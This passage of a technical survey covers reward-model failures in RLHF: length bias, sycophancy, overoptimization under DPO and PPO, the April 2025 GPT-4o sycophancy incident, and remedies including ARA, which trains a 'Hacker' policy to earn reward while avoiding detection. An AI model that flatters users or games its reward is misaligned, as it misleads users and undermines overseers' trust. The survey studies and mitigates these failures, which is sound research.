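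The squared weighting does not suppress a feature that every run learns, such as a preference for lists. The method also requires the models to share pretraining, but Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models are more usefully diverse when their pretraining differs. Weight averaging therefore reduces the effect of label noise with little compute but is poor at catching errors the models share.

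### Collecting fresh labels

The remedies so far make better use of a fixed set of comparisons. Bai and colleagues instead collected new comparisons roughly every week. Each round, they had crowdworkers compare responses from the best policy they could train, mixed the new comparisons with the old ones, and trained a new reward model and a new policy. This added training examples from the high end of the quality range, where the reward model had been least reliable.

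The policies from this process were clearly better, but they also had more data and better training settings. To separate these effects, Bai and colleagues compared two datasets of about 44,000 comparisons each. One came entirely from the original models. The other contained about 15,000 comparisons from those models, 15,000 on responses selected by an early reward model, and 15,000 from the repeated rounds. With everything else equal, crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture, which shows that the choice of responses to compare matters a great deal even when the number of labels is the same.

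Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula suggests how much repetition might help. Suppose that k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and that α and β stay the same throughout. Adding up the gains gives:

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Repeating the process for k rounds thus adds βd log k. Going from one round to four adds as much as going from four to sixteen, so the first few rounds add the most. The formula must fail at some point, since otherwise endless tiny rounds would produce unlimited gains. Gao and colleagues presented it as a prediction and did not test it.

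Fresh labels are the only remedy that deals directly with the shift away from the training data, but they are also the most expensive, and each round is harder than the last. Bai and colleagues' final reward model chose the right response 74% of the time on the original comparisons but only 67% of the time on those from the latest policies, where both responses were usually good. Reinforcement learning also makes a policy's responses less varied, so new comparisons can cover too narrow a range. The team countered this by deploying several versions of the policy at once. If crowdworkers themselves prefer a flawed kind of response, repeated labelling will reinforce the flaw.

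### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the separate reward model altogether. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the best policy under a KL penalty, π(y|x) = ρ(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x), where ρ is the starting model and Z(x) makes the probabilities for prompt x sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

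r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Computing Z(x) would mean adding up over every possible response, which is impractical. But Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry loss subtracts one response's reward from the other's. What remains is:

loss = −log σ(β log(π(y_w|x) / ρ(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x) / ρ(y_l|x)))

This loss uses only the policy and a frozen copy of the starting model. A developer can minimize it directly on a set of preference pairs, as in ordinary supervised training. The quantity β log(π/ρ) is the policy's implicit reward, which is positive for responses that training has made more likely and negative for those made less likely.

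At the start, π equals ρ, so every implicit reward is zero and the model gives each response in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred. Each update makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and gives the most weight to pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly. If people would prefer one response to the other 69% of the time, the reward gap needs to be 0.8. With β at 0.1, producing that gap requires the ratio between the two responses' probabilities to change by a factor of e^8, or about 3,000.

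DPO needs only two of PPO's four models, the policy and the frozen starting model, and it doesn't generate responses from the policy during training. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO controlled sentiment better than PPO and did at least as well on summarization and single-turn dialogue.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that, even with the change of formula, DPO can represent any reward function, up to a constant for each prompt that does not affect training. The implicit reward can score any response, so a DPO-trained policy can also serve as a reward model.

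It is much less certain how well those scores generalize to new responses. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that the loss depends only on the ratio between the two responses' probabilities. Suppose the starting model generates each of two responses 2% of the time. Training could move them to 4% and 1%, or to 0.4% and 0.1%, and the loss would be the same. In the second case, the preferred response has become five times rarer, and 3.5 percentage points of probability have moved to responses that nobody compared. The implicit reward of those responses has risen without any evidence that they are good. In ordinary RLHF, the policy would generate some of them during training, and the reward model would at least score them.

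Developers often make this problem worse by running DPO on public datasets of responses that other models wrote. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) distinguishes two resulting mismatches, one between the data and the initial policy and another between the data and the final policy. Rafailov and colleagues suggest reducing the mismatch with the initial policy by first fine-tuning the starting model on the preferred responses.

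DPO-trained policies also overoptimize, even though there is no separate proxy reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tests DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of gold reward. As the policies moved further from their starting model, their win rates followed the same form of curve that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning, d(α − β log d). This curve had half the fitting error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Smaller models, and models with tighter KL budgets, relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length during training changed the trade-off between KL and win rate, but the policies still overoptimized, possibly more than before.

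## Length, flattery and style as shortcuts to a high score

Policies trained against a reward model often write longer answers, although labellers rarely want length for its own sake. The reward model scores longer answers higher because the answers people chose in its training data tend to be longer. This is a spurious correlation, in which a feature goes along with an outcome without causing it. Agreement with the user can become a shortcut in the same way, and so can formatting, as lists did in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

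### How a reward model learns the wrong feature

In an invented dataset of 1,000 preference pairs, labellers always choose the more complete answer and pay no attention to length. But more complete answers tend to be longer, and in 650 of the pairs the more complete answer is also the longer one. The longer answer therefore wins 65% of the time.

A reward model that recognized completeness perfectly would gain nothing from using length. Suppose instead that it identifies the more complete answer 70% of the time, and that its mistakes are unrelated to length. The Bradley–Terry scores that best fit the labels then give the answer it judges more complete an advantage of log(0.70/0.30), or 0.85, and the longer answer an advantage of log(0.65/0.35), or 0.62. An answer with both advantages has a predicted 81% chance of winning. When the two cues favor different answers, the one judged more complete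 has a 56% chance. Both predictions are correct for this dataset, and the fitted scores reward length because it is evidence of completeness here.

Accuracy on held-out pairs would not expose the problem. When the cues conflict, the model still picks the complete-looking answer, so it is right 70% of the time, as often as a model that ignores length. The difference between the two models shows up only when a policy trains against them, because padding adds length without adding completeness. If the network has learned to add, say, 0.62 to the reward for every 100 extra words, then 300 words of padding add 1.86, more than twice the reward for looking complete.

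### How much of the gain was length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how PPO training changed the length of responses from 7-billion-parameter Llama models. They used three public datasets: WebGPT (long answers to general questions, with human labels), Stack (technical questions, with labels derived from upvotes) and RLCD (conversations with synthetic labels). Average length rose from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

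To find out how much of the higher reward came from length, the team sorted responses into bands 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each band. Improvement within bands made up 2.0% of the total gain on WebGPT, 27.2% on RLCD and 53.4% on Stack. The rest came from responses moving into longer bands. The WebGPT figure is less reliable because few responses from before and after training were of similar length. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the WebGPT share was 15.1%.

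The team then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored responses only by how close they came to a target length. Language model judges preferred the resulting policy to the starting model 56% of the time on WebGPT, compared with 58% for ordinary PPO. The figures were 64% and 63% on RLCD, and 59% and 58% on Stack.

A simple preference for long answers among the judges doesn't explain all the results. Picking the longest of eight samples from the starting model gave longer WebGPT answers than the length formula did, 141 tokens against 118, but won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty rules out repetitive padding and so forces the policy to lengthen its answers with description. The experiment therefore leaves open how much length matters to quality, but it does show that these reward models contributed little that a word count could not.

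The preference data favoured longer answers only slightly. Always guessing that the longer answer won would be right 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD, all below the 65% of the invented dataset. But among eight responses to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward averaged 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. WebGPT had the smallest imbalance but the strongest correlation, and its reward model was the least accurate, at 61.5%. This fits the idea that reward models rely more on length when quality is hard to judge. During training, the models' predictions stayed close to 50/50 on most pairs. Their confident predictions, whether right or wrong, mostly favoured the longer answer.

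These experiments used small models and reward models from 2023, but the effect persists. When Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained the newer Llama-3.1-8B using PPO without protection against reward hacking, its responses grew from 142 tokens to 341 (*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*).

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear even when it is wrong. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for its source in Anthropic's human preference comparisons. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of responses using 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more assertive. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict people's choices from those features. The regression was right 71.3% of the time, about as often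 as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Any one feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by at most about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one, and truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred.

The team also wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user above a plain correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply scored higher 45% of the time.

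The 95% figure probably overstates how much the reward model favors agreement. The plain corrections gave no details, while the agreeing replies were the best of 4,096 samples as scored by another reward model, so they also had the advantage of detail and polish. The 45% figure is more informative because both replies gave arguments. Crowdworkers who compared the same two kinds of reply, without access to the internet, usually preferred the true one, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Flattery can't explain their errors, because they did not hold the misconceptions themselves and simply could not tell which argument was right.

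Best-of-N selection with the Claude 2 reward model made some kinds of sycophancy rarer, while reinforcement learning against it made some kinds more common. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so the reward model cannot have been its only source.

Newer measurements suggest that human preferences contribute less to flattery, and that their contribution varies more between datasets. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) used a language model to grade how far responses in three human preference datasets agreed with users' claims. The share of comparisons in which the chosen response was more agreeable than the rejected one exceeded the share in which it was less agreeable by 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena (votes by users of a public comparison site) and 1.5 in Community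 Alignment (choices by annotators in five countries). Ties were the most common result in all three.

Much of the gap came from cases where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. The datasets differed when the user was wrong. For invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in the Anthropic data and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

This weakens the claim that people generally reward flattery, but reward models may still learn to favor it. Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won 59% of the time in both the Anthropic data and Chatbot Arena, an imbalance about as large as the one for length in Singhal and colleagues' datasets. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that when a dataset is full of correct claims, people can have good reasons to prefer agreement, but a model trained on their choices can still learn that agreement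 in general earns reward. They did not train reward models on the data to test this.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) tested public reward models on prompts containing a user's false belief. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Best-of-N selection increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others.

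Their theory explains why a reward model that favours correction on most prompts can still make a policy more sycophantic. Let m₁ be the average of e^(r/β) over the starting model's agreeing responses, and m₀ the same average over its corrections. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀.

Suppose the starting model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, β is 0.1, and all agreeing responses to a prompt score 0.2 higher than all correcting ones. The odds of agreement rise by a factor of e², or 7.4, which raises agreement from 20% to 65%. If the agreeing responses score 0.2 lower instead, agreement falls to 3%. If 35% of prompts are of the first kind and 65% are of the second, overall agreement rises from 20% to 25%, because agreement rises by 45 percentage points on the first kind and falls by only 17 on the second. If the starting model almost never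 agreed with false beliefs, the same score differences would raise overall agreement by far fewer percentage points.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt labels the responses, because people favour answers that match what they already believe. The large gap in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own prompts, is consistent with this, but the three datasets differ in too many other ways to test the conjecture.

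### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, exposed a very large number of users to these problems. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday, April 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had recognised the problem and changed the model's system prompt as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

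OpenAI published two accounts. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and did not mention a new reward signal. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained that OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and that the update had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI believed that these changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

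A small change in the weight of one signal can be enough to favour flattery. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flattering answer scores 0.3 lower than a candid one on the main signal and 0.5 higher on the thumbs signal. If the thumbs signal has a weight of 0.5, the flattering answer scores 0.05 lower overall. At a weight of 0.7 it scores 0.05 higher, and training pushes the policy towards flattery. OpenAI did not publish the real weights or retrain the model without the thumbs signal, and it called its explanation an early assessment, so how much each cause contributed is unknown.

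Memory may have contributed. OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found a broad effect in a controlled test with invented users. Placing a one-paragraph user profile just before the question increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by an average of seven percentage points.

OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. The automated evaluations looked good, but none of those that could affect a launch measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial also seemed to like the new model, but the trial relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it had the same weakness as the reward signal it was supposed to check. Some expert testers had reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the positive results and released the update, which it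 later called the wrong decision.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, block launches over behaviour and personality problems even when the metrics look good, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. In its earlier post, it also promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction when using feedback. Only this last change affects how OpenAI builds the reward signal, since the others are ways to detect a bad one.

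### Repairs for a bias that developers can name

Developers who know which feature is inflating scores can subtract points for it, but this worked poorly for length. When Singhal and colleagues added a length penalty to the reward, training failed on two of their three datasets. On the third, responses shrank from 94 tokens to 72, but judges preferred them to ordinary PPO's responses only 44% of the time.

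Shapira and colleagues derive an equivalent penalty for agreement. Whenever m₁ is larger than m₀, it subtracts β log(m₁/m₀) from the score of every response that agrees with a false belief. In the example above, the penalty is 0.2 and agreement stays at 20%. The resulting policy is the closest to the ordinary RLHF result among all policies that are no more sycophantic than the starting model. But to apply the penalty, developers need to know which prompts contain false beliefs and which responses endorse them. A detector for this would make mistakes, which a policy could learn to exploit. The team has not yet trained a model with the penalty.

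Sharma and colleagues tried a method that took much less work. Before each conversation, they added a short exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees, and had the Claude 2 reward model score the whole text. Best-of-N selection with these scores gave less sycophantic responses than selection with the ordinary scores. The reward model evidently had some information about truthfulness that its usual scores did not fully reflect.

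*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) separates length from quality inside the reward model. The network has two output layers, one trained to track length and the other trained to be uncorrelated with it. Developers then discard the first and use the second as the reward. This gave a better trade-off between quality and length under two reinforcement learning algorithms. In Beigi and colleagues' later comparison, the method reduced the average response from 341 tokens to 192 without lowering similarity to reference summaries.

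ODIN requires its users to know in advance that length is the problem, and it can remove useful signal along with the length bias. In the invented dataset, complete answers are longer, so a score with no correlation to length cannot fully track completeness.

Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, instead give the reward model length as an explicit input, along with toxicity, refusal and similarity to the prompt. Their models became better at telling chosen responses from rejected ones, but this does not stop a policy from raising its score through length.

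### Changing the training pairs

Another approach is to break the correlation in the data. In the invented dataset, a developer could discard 300 of the 650 pairs in which the longer answer won. Length would then predict nothing, at the cost of 30% of the labels. Singhal and colleagues balanced their datasets in roughly this way, with very uneven results:

- On Stack, the policy's responses fell from 257 tokens to 148, and judges preferred them to those of ordinary PPO 57% of the time.
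- On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing.
- On RLCD, the correlation between length and reward hardly moved, from 0.67 to 0.62.

They also tried adding pairs that match a losing answer with a winning answer to a different question, and labelling the losing answer as better because it is at least on topic. Winning answers tend to be longer, so the longer answer in these new pairs is usually the one labelled worse. This method doesn't require anyone to identify length as the problem beforehand. The correlation between length and reward fell to between 0.35 and 0.43 on the three datasets, and accuracy stayed level or improved slightly. Policies trained with the resulting reward models still usually wrote longer answers than the starting model.

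RRM, a 2024 method by Liu, Xiong and colleagues, extends this idea. It also takes both answers from a different prompt and labels them a tie, which trains the reward model not to prefer one under the new prompt for whatever made it win under the original. The method doesn't need a list of biases, but it assumes that real quality depends on the prompt and that artefacts do not. Length and formatting fit that assumption fairly well, but sycophancy does not, because whether an answer flatters the user depends on what the user said.

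Crome, from 2025, requires a description of quality rather than of the bias. A language model lists what should make an answer good, such as accuracy, and rewrites answers to change one of those qualities at a time. Other pairs added to the training data differ mainly in features that should not matter, and the reward model learns to score both answers in each pair equally. The method therefore depends on how complete the list is and on whether the rewrites change only what they are supposed to.

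### Searching for the reward model's errors

The last group of methods looks for errors that nobody has listed. REFORM (ACL 2026) uses the reward model's scores to steer a language model towards responses that the reward model misjudges, then adds those responses to the training data and retrains the reward model.

Beigi and colleagues' Adversarial Reward Auditing (ARA) leaves the reward model unchanged and trains two other models, a Hacker and an Auditor. The Hacker is a policy that learns to earn high rewards while avoiding detection. The Auditor is a small classifier that uses the reward model's internal activations to estimate the probability that a response is genuinely good.

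A high-scoring response from the Hacker might simply be good, so ARA selects only suspicious ones as the Auditor's examples of exploitation. These responses score above the human-preferred answer, but their activations differ from the rejected answer's in a direction unlike the one that leads from the rejected answer to the preferred one.

The trained Auditor then scales the reward for an ordinary policy. The policy receives R × A^γ, where R is the reward, A is the Auditor's probability and γ sets the severity of the penalty. At γ = 2, a reward of 5 becomes 4.05 if A is 0.9 but only 0.2 if A is 0.2. This works only for positive rewards, since shrinking a negative reward towards zero would help a bad response. Developers therefore have to set the zero point first.

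Beigi and colleagues compared ARA with other methods on Llama-3.1-8B. The sycophancy test measured whether a model kept a correct answer when the user disagreed. The length figures come from separate runs.

| Method | What it needs in advance | Sycophancy | Helpfulness score | Length, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 |
| Ordinary PPO | – | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 |
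| ODIN | The feature to remove | 48.4% | 67.2 | 192 |
| Ensemble of reward models | Models with different errors | 49.8% | 66.9 | 219 |
| Retraining on the Hacker's responses | Examples found by the Hacker | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 |
| ARA | Access to the reward model's activations | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 |

Retraining on the Hacker's responses, an approach similar to REFORM, accounts for most of the reduction in both sycophancy and length. Adding the Auditor improves the results further and avoids most of the loss in helpfulness. An Auditor trained only on sycophancy also cut length, from 347 tokens to 178, so the method can catch some biases it was not trained on.

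ARA still needs some prior knowledge. Beigi and colleagues checked their examples of good responses against a measure of true quality for each task, and they chose the Auditor's size and γ separately for each task. They tested only models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The Hacker can also miss some kinds of error. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) showed in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* that reward models also give high scores to some meaningless text, which a Hacker held close to ordinary language is unlikely to produce.

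A more basic limit is that ARA treats the human choices as correct. If labellers preferred a flattering answer, flattery becomes part of the direction that the Auditor learns to trust. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that flaws in the preference data may need a different remedy. REFORM and RRM have the same limit to the extent that they keep the original labels. These methods can remove a shortcut that the reward model learned. But where a wrong answer persuaded people, as on Sharma and colleagues' hardest misconceptions, the labels have to come from a person or system better able to judge.

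## Replacing most human labels with labels from language models

Human preference labels take time and money to collect, and people often disagree about them. NVIDIA hired about 1,000 annotators to rate responses for *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024). Their early agreement on helpfulness was only 0.465, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The annotators could not judge programming or languages other than English, so the team removed those prompts. Specialists can fill such gaps, but they are scarcer and cost more.

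A language model can label pairs on almost any subject for a small fraction of the cost of human labelling. Researchers call these labels AI feedback, and they call training on the resulting rewards reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The risk is that the reward model learns to predict the labelling model's choices instead of what people want.

### Labelling from a written principle

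Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced Anthropic's human labels for harmlessness but kept the human labels for helpfulness. Crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, so the company's earlier assistant often refused to discuss sensitive subjects at all. The new method works as follows:

1. A helpful model answers prompts designed to provoke harmful responses, then criticizes and rewrites its answers according to written principles. Fine-tuning a pretrained model on the rewrites produces the starting policy.
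2. The starting policy writes two answers, A and B, to each harmful prompt.
3. A separate feedback model reads the conversation, both answers and one of 16 principles, drawn at random. One principle asks which answer a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give.
4. The feedback model assigns a probability to each of the two choices. Scaled to sum to one, these probabilities become the label.
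5. A reward model trains on these labels together with the human helpfulness labels, and reinforcement learning proceeds as usual.

A label of this kind is called a soft label because it records a degree of preference. If p is the probability for A, and d is A's score minus B's, the loss is:

loss = −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d)

The loss is lowest when σ(d) equals p. For example, if the feedback model gives A a probability of 0.45 and B a probability of 0.30, p is 0.6 and the best score gap is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. With a hard label of 1, the loss would keep falling as the gap grew. Soft labels worked much better than hard ones, probably because the feedback model's probabilities were fairly well calibrated.

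Asking the feedback model to reason step by step made it more accurate on a set of 438 test comparisons. But the reasoning usually committed it to one answer, which pushed its probabilities close to 0% or 100%. The team therefore limited them to between 40% and 60%. This kept the target gap to at most 0.41, whereas a probability of 99% would have given a gap of 4.6. Without the limit, policies learned to give more extreme responses.

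The final dataset contained 182,831 AI-labelled comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human-labelled ones for helpfulness. Crowdworkers found the resulting policy more harmless than one trained on human labels for both, and it was almost never evasive. This comparison favours the AI labels, though, because the evaluators were told to prefer thoughtful answers over evasive ones, while the people who labelled the older data were not. The result is therefore stronger evidence that developers can cheaply correct a bad labelling rule than that models judge harm better than people do.

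The policy could still exploit the new reward model. With too much training, the policy became overly harsh or added stock reassurances to most of its answers. Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help.

### Human and AI labels for the same pairs

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) at Google compared human and model labels more directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They took human-labelled pairs for three tasks and had a large model, PaLM 2 L, label the same pairs. They then trained a small reward model on each set of labels, trained a small policy against each reward model, and had people judge the policies.

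| Task | Reward model accuracy, human labels | Reward model accuracy, AI labels | Policy result, human labels | Policy result, AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | 79.3% | 74.2% | 73% preferred to starting policy | 71% preferred |
| Helpful dialogue | 76.0% | 67.8% | 64% preferred to starting policy | 63% preferred |
| Harmless dialogue | 72.1% | 69.7% | 76% of responses harmless | 88% harmless |

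In direct comparisons, people preferred the policy trained with AI labels over the one trained with human labels 50% of the time for summarization and 52% for helpful dialogue. Neither rate differed significantly from an even split. The starting policy's responses were harmless 64% of the time. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

The AI-labelled reward models predicted human choices less accurately, but the policies trained with them were as good or better. Part of the accuracy gap probably exists because the test labels came from the same source as the human training labels. A reward model can therefore score higher on the test by learning labellers' habits that don't improve a policy.

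Larger labelling models matched human choices more often. On summaries, PaLM 2 L did so 78.0% of the time, compared with 73.8% for a smaller version and 62.7% for the smallest. Smaller models were also more affected by the order of the responses. When shown each pair of summaries in both orders, the smallest model chose the same position both times in 56% of pairs, compared with 18% for the largest.

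To correct for position bias, the team labelled every pair in both orders and averaged the results. If a model gives summary A a 90% chance of being better when it comes first and a 30% chance when it comes second, the final label is 60%. Averaging cancels a constant preference for one position, but it doesn't remove a preference for long or confident answers, because that preference is the same in either order.

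Combining human and AI labels did not improve on human labels alone, but the team tried only simple ways of combining them. Later work gained more from human labels by using them to guide the labelling model.

### Large synthetic datasets and small human ones

Cheap labels made it possible to build much larger public datasets. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) collected 63,967 instructions and had four models, drawn from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, which gave 340,025 preference pairs. To keep the scoring consistent, GPT-4 was given all four answers at once and had to explain its scores. The pool included models of different sizes from the same families, so that a family's writing style would not reliably indicate quality.

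A 13-billion-parameter reward model trained only on this data matched human choices 66.8% of the time across four older datasets, compared with 60.1% for the best open reward model with results on all four. Adding public human-labelled data raised the new model's accuracy to 71.0%. Using it to pick the best of 16 responses raised a chat model's win rate against an older OpenAI model from 76.5% to 91.5%. However, GPT-4 had supplied the labels and also judged these comparisons, so the gain partly measures agreement with GPT-4.

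Wang and colleagues took the opposite approach with HelpSteer2, which contains only 10,681 prompts with two responses each. At least three people rated every response for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The team clarified its instructions, removed unreliable annotators, and kept only the three ratings that agreed most for each response. It discarded about half of all annotations. Better collection raised agreement on helpfulness from 0.465 to 0.706, and removing responses on which people still disagreed widely raised it to 0.791.

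Wang and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on several human-labelled datasets and tested it on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of responses in which the better one is known. The model scored 88.8% when trained on HelpSteer2, compared with 79.1% and 73.9% when trained on two older datasets, one of them about ten times larger. But an 8-billion-parameter model trained on GPT-4's labels scored 90.8%, so careful human labelling was not clearly better. RewardBench favours models trained on GPT-4's labels, however, because GPT-4 decided which response was correct in some of its pairs.

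*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) extended human labelling to expert subjects. More than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions labelled 40,476 pairs. They needed a relevant degree to label science questions and work experience as a software engineer to label programming questions. They could search the web but not use language models. The researchers argued that GPT-4's own accuracy limits the quality of its labels. They also pointed out that leading AI companies were still hiring human specialists in 2025 despite having the strongest models.

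### Using a few human labels to guide many AI labels

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) combines the two strategies on a much larger scale. The team gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million. Many of the original labels had come from language models, with little quality control.

The first stage ran for eight rounds and produced about a million pairs. Human annotators checked a small set of pairs, which became the gold data. A language model first described each pair, noting the type of task, how objective and controversial the choice was, what a good response needed, and how to judge it. Annotators then corrected these notes and made the final choice. They could use search engines and language models, and had to look up factual claims.

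Language models labelled a larger set, the silver data. In each round, a reward model trained on the silver data and was tested on the gold data. The team then looked for unchecked pairs similar to the gold pairs that the reward model had got wrong or was unsure about. If p is the probability that the reward model gave to the correct response, the number of similar pairs to retrieve was:

k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5

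k = 8(1 − p), rounded up, if p > 0.5

A pair that the reward model got wrong therefore brought in eight new pairs. If the model was right with a probability of 0.6, the pair brought in four, and at 0.9 it brought in one. Each round concentrated new labels where the reward model was weak.

For each retrieved pair, the team gave several language models similar gold pairs with their human labels. Each model then labelled the retrieved pair several times. The team combined each model's answers, then combined the results across models so that no single model's bias would decide the label.

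The second stage covered the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human labelling. If the best reward model from the first stage agreed with a pair's existing label, the pair needed no new judgement. Otherwise, language models judged it with the help of similar gold examples. The team also trained a separate "gold" reward model on the human-checked data alone. A pair stayed in the dataset only if its original label agreed with the gold reward model and with either the language models or the best reward model.

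This filter saves a lot of labelling, but both reward models come from the same small set of human judgements. If the annotators missed a kind of error, both models may accept pairs that contain it.

Liu and colleagues measured what each part contributed in a single round of the first stage. Filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be due to chance. Human filtering raised it by 2.3 points. Showing the language models similar gold examples raised the score by 0.9 points compared with labelling without them. Adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve on the initial reward model.

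A separate test compared ways of using the human annotators. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score by 0.4 points from a baseline of 71.0. The gain over the baseline was 1.1 points when annotators had the prepared notes, and 3.2 points when they followed the full procedure, which included search engines and language models. Most of the benefit of human labelling therefore depended on the information and tools the annotators had. The test does not separate the effect of search from that of language models.

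The resulting reward models outperformed much larger ones. The table below includes RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model picks the correct response despite differences in style, and JudgeBench, which uses difficult questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming.

| Reward model | Parameters | Average of seven benchmarks | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3) | 0.6 billion | 70.9 | 74.4 | 67.6 |
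| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3) | 1.7 billion | 75.2 | 78.7 | 72.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3) | 8 billion | 79.3 | 82.6 | 73.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1) | 8 billion | 85.8 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
| INF-ORM (Llama 3.1) | 70 billion | 73.8 | 75.4 | 70.2 |
| Best HelpSteer3-Preference results (Llama 3.3) | 70 billion | – | 82.4 | 73.7 |

The 1.7-billion-parameter model beat INF-ORM, the best earlier open model, on average, though not on RewardBench or its successor. In an early version of the project, about 290,000 filtered pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to do the same. Using a Llama pretrained model instead of a Qwen one, with the same data and model size, raised the score by 6.5 points, a larger difference than any in the labelling tests.

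HelpSteer3-Preference trained reward models on roughly 40,000 human-labelled pairs, and they scored about the same on RM-Bench and JudgeBench as the 8-billion-parameter Qwen version, which was trained on 26 million mostly AI-labelled pairs. But the HelpSteer3-Preference models were almost nine times as large, so the comparison does not show which kind of data is better for a given model.

### Labels from a model's own consistency

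Constitutional AI and Skywork-Reward-V2 both depend on human guidance, through written principles or checked examples. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, instead searched for the most coherent set of labels. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, scores a set of labels by how well a pretrained model can predict each label from all the others. The score should be high when the labels all follow one concept the model has already learned, such as helpfulness.

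Suppose a model can predict each of four labels from the other three with probability 0.9. The log probabilities add up to −0.4. If the labels mix unrelated ideas and the model predicts each with probability 0.3, the total is −4.8, so the search selects the first set over the second. The labels would also be easy to predict if every statement were labelled true, so the method adds simple logical rules, such as that A and B cannot each be better than the other.

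The search starts with a few random labels, usually eight, and adds or revises one label at a time. It fixes any contradictions, then keeps the change if the total score improves. Early on, it also accepts some changes that lower the score, which helps it recover from a bad start.

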